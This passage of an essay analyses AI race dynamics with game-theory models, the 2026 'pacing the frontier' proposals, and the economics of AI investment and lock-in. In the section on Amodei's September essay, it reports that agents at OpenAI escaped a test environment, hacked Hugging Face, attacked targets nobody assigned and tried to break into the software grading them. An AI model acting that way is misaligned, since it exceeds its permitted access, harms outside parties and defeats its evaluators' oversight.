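The stag hunt takes its name from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. With the scores in the table, a developer does better to hold back if its rival holds back (5 against 3) and to race if its rival races (1 against 0). If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back scores 5p on average and racing scores 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is the better choice when p is more than one third.

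That threshold depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If the score for holding back against a racer is −4 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when p is above five sevenths, or about 71%. Two officials can therefore agree that AI is a stag hunt and agree on how far to trust the other side, but still disagree about slowing down because one is more afraid of losing.

### A race in which safety costs speed

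*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the winner's AI may cause a disaster, a possibility that neither of the previous games includes. The n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

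A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. The expected loss is ε/n, because a team has a 1/n chance of winning and now faces an extra risk ε of disaster if it wins. The expected gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and if this value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster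 rises to 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous, which is the model's least expected result. If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to move faster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader is therefore more careful when it is far ahead than when a rival is close behind.

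This can be reconciled with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where restraint fails if rivals can't see what each other are doing, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how strong a rival is tempts a team to cut corners, whereas knowing that a rival has kept its promises gives a team a reason to keep its own. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of building trust, so in practice it may be hard to have one kind of knowledge without the other. They also assume one race with one winner and no binding agreements. In commercial AI, several companies sell comparable systems, so their model of the race is a better guide to what increases the danger than to how large the danger is.

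### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signatories expect progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research, and wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that acceleration. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models improve, without stopping their development or use. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make pacing possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

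The personal comments under *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that some signatories see the race as a stag hunt, in which each developer would hold back if it knew that the others would too. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which would be true in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma if everyone expects the others to race. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt but useless in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where a developer races even if it is sure that its rivals won't.

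Amodei's position changed during the year. In January he still thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. Second, in an accident at OpenAI, agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Wheatley (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software grading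 them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

Amodei also explains why he rejected the idea of a pause when others raised it in 2023. He did not see what researchers would do with the extra time, since the models of that year were too weak to teach them much about controlling strong ones. He now thinks that even a year or two more, spent on studying current models, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

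1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have regulators working inside them in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
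3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify it.

Berkowitz (2026) records in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, head of the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. That evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

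These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because even a developer that plans to race has a reason to praise restraint. It gains if its rivals hold back, scoring 5 instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 instead of 1 in the stag hunt. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and incorporated his own AI company the same month. It is better evidence when a company gives something up. Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public because it had too much safety work to do, which could be a real sacrifice. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

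There is also some evidence of the corner-cutting that Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's AI models began hacking outside systems. This single case can't establish that competition caused the lapse, since managers also ignore warnings in firms without close rivals.

The companies are probably playing something closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt, because a company that kept going while the others waited could win their customers. But the US government can change the scores for American companies by penalizing racing. A penalty of 3 points would reduce the score for racing from 5 to 2 against a restrained rival, and from 1 to −2 against another racer. Holding back would then score higher in both cases, so the companies wouldn't need to trust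 each other. This is the strongest reason to expect that companies within one country could slow down together if its legislature wanted them to.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government chose a measure much weaker than a penalty. On 29 September, President Trump gathered the industry's leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". Basu describes it as a one-page pact between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei signed it but called it "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

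Two weeks earlier, Sacks had been openly hostile to pacing. He and others argued that slowing down would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He also challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he warned in a remark quoted by Berkowitz, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The challenge was a fair test of sincerity, but a harsh one, because in a prisoner's dilemma a sincere company that slows down alone gets the worst outcome.

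Amodei accepts part of the argument about adversaries. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their rivals in authoritarian states, above all China, and that slowing down more would endanger national security. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' formula for a leader whose rivals' strength is known. The United States can use its lead to work on safety, but it would lose the race if it kept slowing down after that lead was gone.

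Berkowitz found no comparable change of view in Beijing. China's objections are about who gains from the rules. Its government has protested for years against American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. The American advocates of pacing want to keep those restrictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, recommends seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Chinese officials could reasonably hear this as a request to slow down and stay behind. If China's payoff from joint restraint in the stag hunt were only 3.5 instead of 5, China would need to be two-thirds sure of American restraint before holding back, rather than one-third sure. Defenders of the controls can reply that without them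 the United States would have no lead and so could not slow down at all.

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI in the autumn. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice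 of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

None of these steps requires either country to train its next model more slowly. But a hotline gives the two countries regular contact and some information about each other's problems, and countries in a repeated game need both to show restraint.

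It is hard to tell which game the two states are playing because it depends on each government's beliefs, which the other cannot observe. If each government thinks the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other for good, they are in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and talks can achieve little. If each thinks an uncontrolled AI would ruin the winner as well, they are in a stag hunt, and talks could matter a great deal. The phrase "under human control" is compatible with both beliefs, since a government can want to control its own AI and still want to be first.

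### The proposals of November

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. This dispute matters for the repeated game because rivals will notice late or never if a company can look restrained on the agreed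 measure while racing by other means.

Amodei proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

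Anthropic also took some steps by itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) notes that the law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's 14. The prisoner's dilemma predicts such a gap, because a wait that does a company little harm when everyone observes it can do much more harm when the company observes it alone.

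Some critics consider the voluntary wait almost nothing. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped in September to gain. Even with the six-week delay added, Anthropic's voluntary measures would not, on these numbers, provide the time Amodei says is needed. Amodei himself calls the wait a "first small step" and an experiment.

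### Doubts about the race

Many people who want to slow AI development doubt that participants in the race have as little choice as they say. Companies in the race also help create it. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes good safety practices attractive to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. If Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, as he believes, their spread to other companies doesn't justify speeding up the field.

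Winning the race may also be worth less than a temptation score of 5, which makes sense only if the country that builds superintelligence first can control it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. A more capable swarm might harm the country that built it. If racing is likely to end in disaster for everybody, racing against a restrained rival could score less than joint restraint, which would make the game a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

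Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has ways to slow China down other than outrunning it. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In a stag hunt, this approach makes sense if the pause raises China's estimate of p. The downside is limited as long as the pause is shorter than the lead.

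### Doubts about slowing down

Opponents of slowing down can use some of the same reasoning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is careful because it is ahead. If it pauses, the second team draws closer, and both have less room for safety when the race resumes. Lifland's pause would therefore reduce the lead that would make an American developer careful if the negotiations failed. China might also benefit from prolonging the negotiations, since the American lead would shrink during the pause.

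The charge of regulatory capture has some theoretical support too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes safer as the number of teams falls, provided that either nobody's capability is known or everybody's is, and they suggest encouraging groups to merge. An established company that wanted to keep out competitors would recommend the same thing. Competition law exists largely because businesses that agree to limit what they offer usually do so at their customers' expense, which helps explain why the second step of Amodei's plan needs government support. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to let someone other than the largest developers write the limits, though it doesn't refute their warnings.

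If AI does what its developers hope, delaying it would mean more deaths. Amodei expects that it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Each year of delay would put other families in that position. He accepts the delay because he thinks the extra time would greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody has measured by how much. His question from 2023 is still a good one, since companies could spend the extra months on products instead of safety. He hopes that embedded evaluators would notice if they did.

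Amodei shares the strongest of these objections, at least to a complete halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, a country with a lead of that length could slow down alone. If it takes many years, the critics of slowing are right that a purely American effort would fail, and China would have to take part.

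### What pacing would leave in place

Pacing would slow the arrival of new capabilities and leave existing deployment as it is. Amodei wrote in September that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research on more capable models, so it would not stop customers from using the new model. Lifland's pause also applies to research and development. Senator Sanders has asked for more. Berkowitz describes Sanders's proposal as a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal.

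Meanwhile, the companies kept competing for users. Basu reports that on the day OpenAI signed the White House accord, it also presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life, including a new personal assistant. No promise about pacing prevented this. Businesses that adopt AI because their competitors have it would feel the same pressure even if no developer ever trained a better model.

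Slower progress might even deepen organisations' dependence on AI. A manager who has put off reorganising an office around an AI tool because it changes every few months may go ahead once it stops changing, and dismiss the people who used to do the work.

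## Money already committed to AI

If every developer stopped improving its models tomorrow, technology companies would still have to pay for the data centers, chips and electricity they have ordered, and they would look for ways to use them. Investment can therefore keep AI spreading after the original reasons for investing have gone, which is a large part of what Hughes meant by momentum. A financial crash would not necessarily cause a retreat from AI, because other technologies have kept spreading after their investors lost fortunes.

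### Why a bad investment keeps running

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion. The building costs $2.2 billion, power connections $0.4 billion, and chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion.

Suppose the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty. Ignoring interest, the campus then costs about $1.25 billion a year to own. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour adds about $105 million. If staff and repairs bring the running costs to $200 million, the campus is worth building only if it is expected to earn at least $1.45 billion a year. Once it is built, closing it saves only the $200 million, so the owner does better to keep it open as long as it earns more than that, even if revenue falls 86% below the level that justified construction.

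Economists call money that nobody can get back a sunk cost. Liebowitz and Margolis write in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a firm generally keeps using old equipment while its running costs are lower than the full cost of replacing it. They don't consider this a mistake, because the money spent on the old equipment is gone whatever the firm does next. Similarly, a company that regrets what it spent on training a model will still sell access to it as long as customers pay more than it costs to run the model for them.

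The lifespan of the chips limits how long this can last. After five years the owner of the campus has to decide whether to spend another $5.6 billion on new equipment, which would have to earn about $1.3 billion a year to cover its purchase and running costs. If the campus earns only $500 million a year, the owner will run the old chips until they fail and not replace them. Sunk costs can therefore keep a data center running for some years, but they kept railways running for much longer because tunnels and embankments last for generations.

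### What the companies have promised to spend

As of late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had agreed to spend more than $3 trillion in future years, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of it is rent on leases that have not yet started, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is other orders. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. The total includes spending that has little to do with data centers, such as on Meta's consumer gadgets and the content that Alphabet and Amazon license. It leaves out debt and leases already in force, according to 凤凰网.

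Capital spending is what companies pay for buildings and equipment in a given year. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts now expect the same five companies' capital spending to reach $892 billion in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027. In September 2025 they had expected $465 billion and $495 billion. The forecasts were still rising this summer, when *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a figure of $745 billion for 2026.

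These sums include a lot of spending on things other than AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that Amazon spends heavily on warehouses, and that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. They add that the companies increasingly lease data centers, so capital spending could also understate what they devote to AI.

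Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Adding these figures together would count some money more than once. A chip order counts as a commitment when a company places it and as capital spending when the chips arrive, and the same payment is also part of Nvidia's revenue.

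### Leases and loans

The companies used to pay for most of this out of profits, but the spending has now pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the largest companies' extra computing needs will cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, and that outside investors will supply more than half. He also cites an estimate by the ratings agency Moody's that these companies have signed leases worth about $970 billion, $660 billion of which is not on their balance sheets.

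In one such deal, Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion campus project to the investment firm Blue Owl. Their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 at 6.58%, which comes to almost $1.8 billion in interest in the first year. Meta is to rent the campus from 2029 to 2049 in five four-year terms. It may leave at the end of any term, but the owners would then sell the property, and Meta would have to pay the difference if the price fell below a guaranteed minimum.

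Meta may therefore owe a large sum if it leaves the campus, and it can earn money from the campus only if it stays and pays rent. This gives it a strong reason to find uses for the computing power, including uses that nobody had in mind when it signed. Still, the contract allows Meta to leave, and its advertising business could pay for that. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable second business, so they have fewer ways to meet their obligations if demand for AI is lower than expected.

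Other deals carry more risk for lenders. Researchers at Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describe loans secured by AI chips, which may be nearly worthless if the lender seizes them after four years. The revenue to repay all this is also uncertain. *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the biggest technology companies.

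### How much growth depends on AI

Estimates of how much American economic growth comes from AI investment range from almost none to nearly all. Gizmodo collected three estimates for 2025. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information-processing equipment and software. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put the contribution for the whole year at "basically zero".

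Much of the gap comes from imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. When an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $1 billion for imports, so GDP stays the same.

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve count investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. On this basis, AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about 35%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Imports took away 0.45 points, so ignoring them would raise the share to about 56%. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* gives a higher share, averaged over three quarters. All these estimates include some ordinary office computers and software, because the national accounts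 have no separate entry for AI.

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter and that business investment grew at 12.7%, its fastest rate since 2020. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. If companies cancelled their server orders, much of the immediate loss would therefore fall on factories in Asia.

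Share prices may tie the American economy to AI more closely than construction does. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that households have been spending freely because AI has made their shares more valuable. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth stayed flat in 2026, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A stock market fall of about 7% between June and December would have been enough to keep wealth flat. This gives any government a reason to avoid measures that would frighten AI investors, even if it doubts the technology's value.

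### The people who want it to continue

Spending on this scale gives businesses and local governments a reason to want it to continue. Builders, electricity companies and chip suppliers have hired people and expanded factories, expecting more orders. Local governments compete for data centers by offering tax exemptions, then come to rely on the taxes the centers still pay. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, these taxes fund a large part of the county's budget and have helped it cut tax rates on homes.

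The spending also creates opponents, including residents who don't want a data center nearby. Home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centers. Baker adds that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers and that computer prices are rising. These losses are spread thinly over many people, who are harder to organize than a few companies with a great deal at stake.

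The AI industry has organised politically. Leading the Future, a political fund started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. That is a large sum in American politics, but the five biggest spenders on data centres are forecast to spend as much about every 75 minutes in 2026, so the industry could easily afford to give far more.

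AI companies don't always agree on what to ask of government, and they don't always get what they ask for. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, although several of the largest technology companies had lobbied for the ban. President Trump pursued a similar aim by executive order that December, but a later president can undo an order more easily than a law.

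If AI companies ran out of money, they might ask the government to rescue them. Serious debate about this began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow money for chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other developers would replace any that failed.

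Sacks's argument works for the failure of one company but is weaker for a crash that hits all the companies at once. Supporters of a rescue could say that the losses would spread to insurers and pension funds, and that China would gain. Opponents could answer that lenders who expect a rescue will finance projects they ought to refuse. Lenders don't seem to be counting on a rescue so far. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* reports that the price of insuring against default by the big technology companies has risen, especially for those with lower credit ratings.

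A government can rescue a company without saving its owners. In 2009 the US government paid for General Motors to go through bankruptcy, and the company kept making cars even though its old shareholders lost almost everything. A similar rescue of an AI developer would keep its products in use more reliably than leaving the company to its creditors would.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

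Money can also build momentum by winning early users, if their presence makes a product more attractive to others. The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how this can make a small lead permanent. In the model that Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets out, people replace outdated machines one at a time, and each must choose between two new technologies, A and B. A user who prefers A gets

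a + rn from A, and b + rm from B,

where n and m are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, and a is greater than b. The term r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds, for example because makers improve a product as they gain experience with it. The user abandons A when b + rm is greater than a + rn, which is the same as

m − n > (a − b)/r.

If a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1, the threshold is 2/0.1 = 20. Suppose 30 people have chosen A. If 45 have chosen B, a user who prefers A still gets more value from A (13) than from B (12.5). If 55 have chosen B, its value to that user rises to 13.5, and the user will choose B.

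Arthur assumes that half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and that they arrive in random order. If the second group's preferences mirror the first's, they give up B when A is more than 20 ahead. Until one technology has that large a lead, everyone chooses the one they naturally prefer, and the lead changes at random, like the score in a coin-tossing game. Eventually one technology gets 21 ahead, on average after 21² = 441 choices, and everyone chooses it from then on. Which technology wins depends on which group happens to have more early arrivals.

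Reversing the result becomes more expensive as the lead grows. Persuading the next person who prefers A to choose A takes a subsidy of just over 1 when B is 30 ahead, and more than 8 when B is 100 ahead. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can make lock-in more likely, since people may choose a technology because they think it will win.

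### Is lock-in harmful, and does AI have it?

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices constrain later ones but deny that this usually does harm. They distinguish three cases. In the first, people can't easily leave the path they are on, but it is as good as any other. In the second, they later discover that another path would have been better, though nobody could have known this when they chose. In the third, people could have known about a better option and achieved it, but they failed to. They consider the third case rare because anyone who sees that a better arrangement is possible can usually profit by organising it. They reject the two most famous examples, arguing that the VHS video format was not inferior to Betamax and that the evidence against the standard typewriter keyboard is poor.

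Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is a good answer to people who see market failure everywhere, but it depends on a strict definition of a mistake. By that definition, no mistake has occurred if millions of people would gain from switching but getting them to agree would cost more than the gain, even though those people are still stuck. Whether a society can leave a technology depends on the cost of leaving, which can be prohibitive even if adopting the technology was sensible.

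A better reason to doubt that Arthur's model applies to AI is that its assumptions fit chatbots badly. Users in the model choose once and keep their choice, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber can cancel at the end of the month. The benefit r also seems small, because one person's use of a chatbot does little to make it more useful to a stranger. With r = 0.01, the threshold in the example rises from 20 to 200, and with r = 0, nobody abandons the technology they prefer. More users bring a developer more revenue and data for its next model, but its rivals have so far caught up quickly.

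The model fits chips better, because each program written for Nvidia's chips makes them more useful to the next buyer, and programmers have been writing such programs since Nvidia released its CUDA programming tools in 2007. Even so, Google trains its models on chips of its own design, so a large enough company can train models without Nvidia's.

Lock-in to one supplier also doesn't mean that AI's use must grow. Arthur's model assumes that users need a machine and covers only which one they buy. To apply it to the choice between using AI and not using it, we would have to assume that each firm that adopts AI makes adoption more worthwhile for the next. This may be true in software, where firms can share tools and experience, but it is hard to see such an effect in the economy as a whole while most American businesses don't use AI.

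### Railways, fibre and satellites

Two estimates place AI among the largest investment booms in American history, several of which ended badly for investors. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that data centers and their equipment will take up about 2.8% of American GDP a year up to 2032, compared with 2.4% for railways between 1865 and 1890 and 0.8% for telecommunications between 1996 and 2003. His projection assumes that companies will build everything they have announced. Slok and colleagues put the largest companies' capital spending at an average of 1.9% of GDP over 2022 to 2029, which is also partly a forecast.

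In the mid-1840s, the British Parliament approved thousands of miles of new railway. Share prices then fell by more than half. Companies never built about a third of the approved lines, but they finished most of the others, and many are still in use. After the American panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's railway mileage went bankrupt. Courts appointed managers to keep the trains running while creditors argued over who owned them.

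The telecommunications bust followed the same course. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic and Pacific, listed assets of $22 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The next year a Singaporean company bought a majority stake for $250 million. Most of the debt that had driven Global Crossing to look for revenue was gone, but the cables went on carrying traffic, and the new owners could charge less because they did not have to earn back what the cables had cost.

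Bankruptcy can end a technology's use if nobody will cover the running costs. The satellite phone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999 after its backers had spent about $5 billion, and its managers prepared to let the satellites burn up in the atmosphere. A group of investors bought the system for $25 million, and a $72 million contract from the US Defense Department helped keep it in orbit. In the 1960s, British railways closed thousands of miles of rural branch lines that had no such customer.

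### The sale of Character.AI

Investors valued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented personalities, at $1 billion in 2023. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that earlier in the year it had settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

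Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm created in November with backing from the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for Character.AI's app, brand and AI models. It offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a permanent licence to use some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

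If the court approves the sale, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and many may not notice that the app has lost about 97% of its value. Another bidder is ready to buy it if the first sale falls through. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of children's private conversations, and the company now promises not to transfer any account belonging to someone under 18. This is the only part of the deal that takes anything out of use, and the pressure for it came from public officials, not from the company's lack of money.

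Character.AI is a small example. Its buyer gets finished models and an audience, and needs only enough income to run the models. The buyer of a bankrupt frontier developer could also keep its existing models running this way, but would need billions of dollars more to train better ones.

### What a crash would stop

A crash would therefore hit frontier development hardest, because each new generation of models needs fresh money. Investors would refuse to pay for the largest training runs, and companies would try to get out of the $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started. Developers that depend on outside capital might fail or sell themselves to Google or Microsoft, which can fund some research with income from their other businesses. Progress would slow for a time even without an agreement between companies or governments to slow it, but companies short of cash might also cut safety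 spending.

Most existing use would probably survive a crash. Developers that now charge less than their costs would have to raise prices, and some customers would leave. But bankrupt data centers would sell computing power cheaply, as Global Crossing's successors did with fibre, which would help the remaining developers. Nobody would have to delete a model, and people would keep the copies of open-weight models they already hold. Use would shrink substantially only if customers would not cover even the running costs, or if the slump lasted so long that the chips wore out before anyone would pay to replace them.

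A crash would also weaken the industry's political influence, because bankrupt companies have little money to donate and voters who have lost savings want someone to blame. Legislators could then pass laws they would have rejected during the boom, as Congress did in July 2002 when it passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act days after the telecommunications company WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. The act tightened corporate accounting rules but did not restrict the use of WorldCom's network.

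## What economies and people would lose by going back

Most AI would stay in use after a financial crash because customers would keep paying for it. A government that banned AI would have to answer to those customers at elections. According to the dependence argument, a country whose output, public services and defense rely on AI cannot give it up without a loss that no government would survive. By the time a country relies on AI that much, employers will have let go the people who used to do the work, and hospitals and tax offices will have changed their procedures to suit the software. An army that gave up AI would be weaker than one that kept it.

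The argument can hold even if AI has made the country worse off overall, since voters may regret adopting it and still refuse to accept the losses from giving it up. It is an argument for practical irreversibility, so it depends on how large those losses would be.

### What makes up the loss

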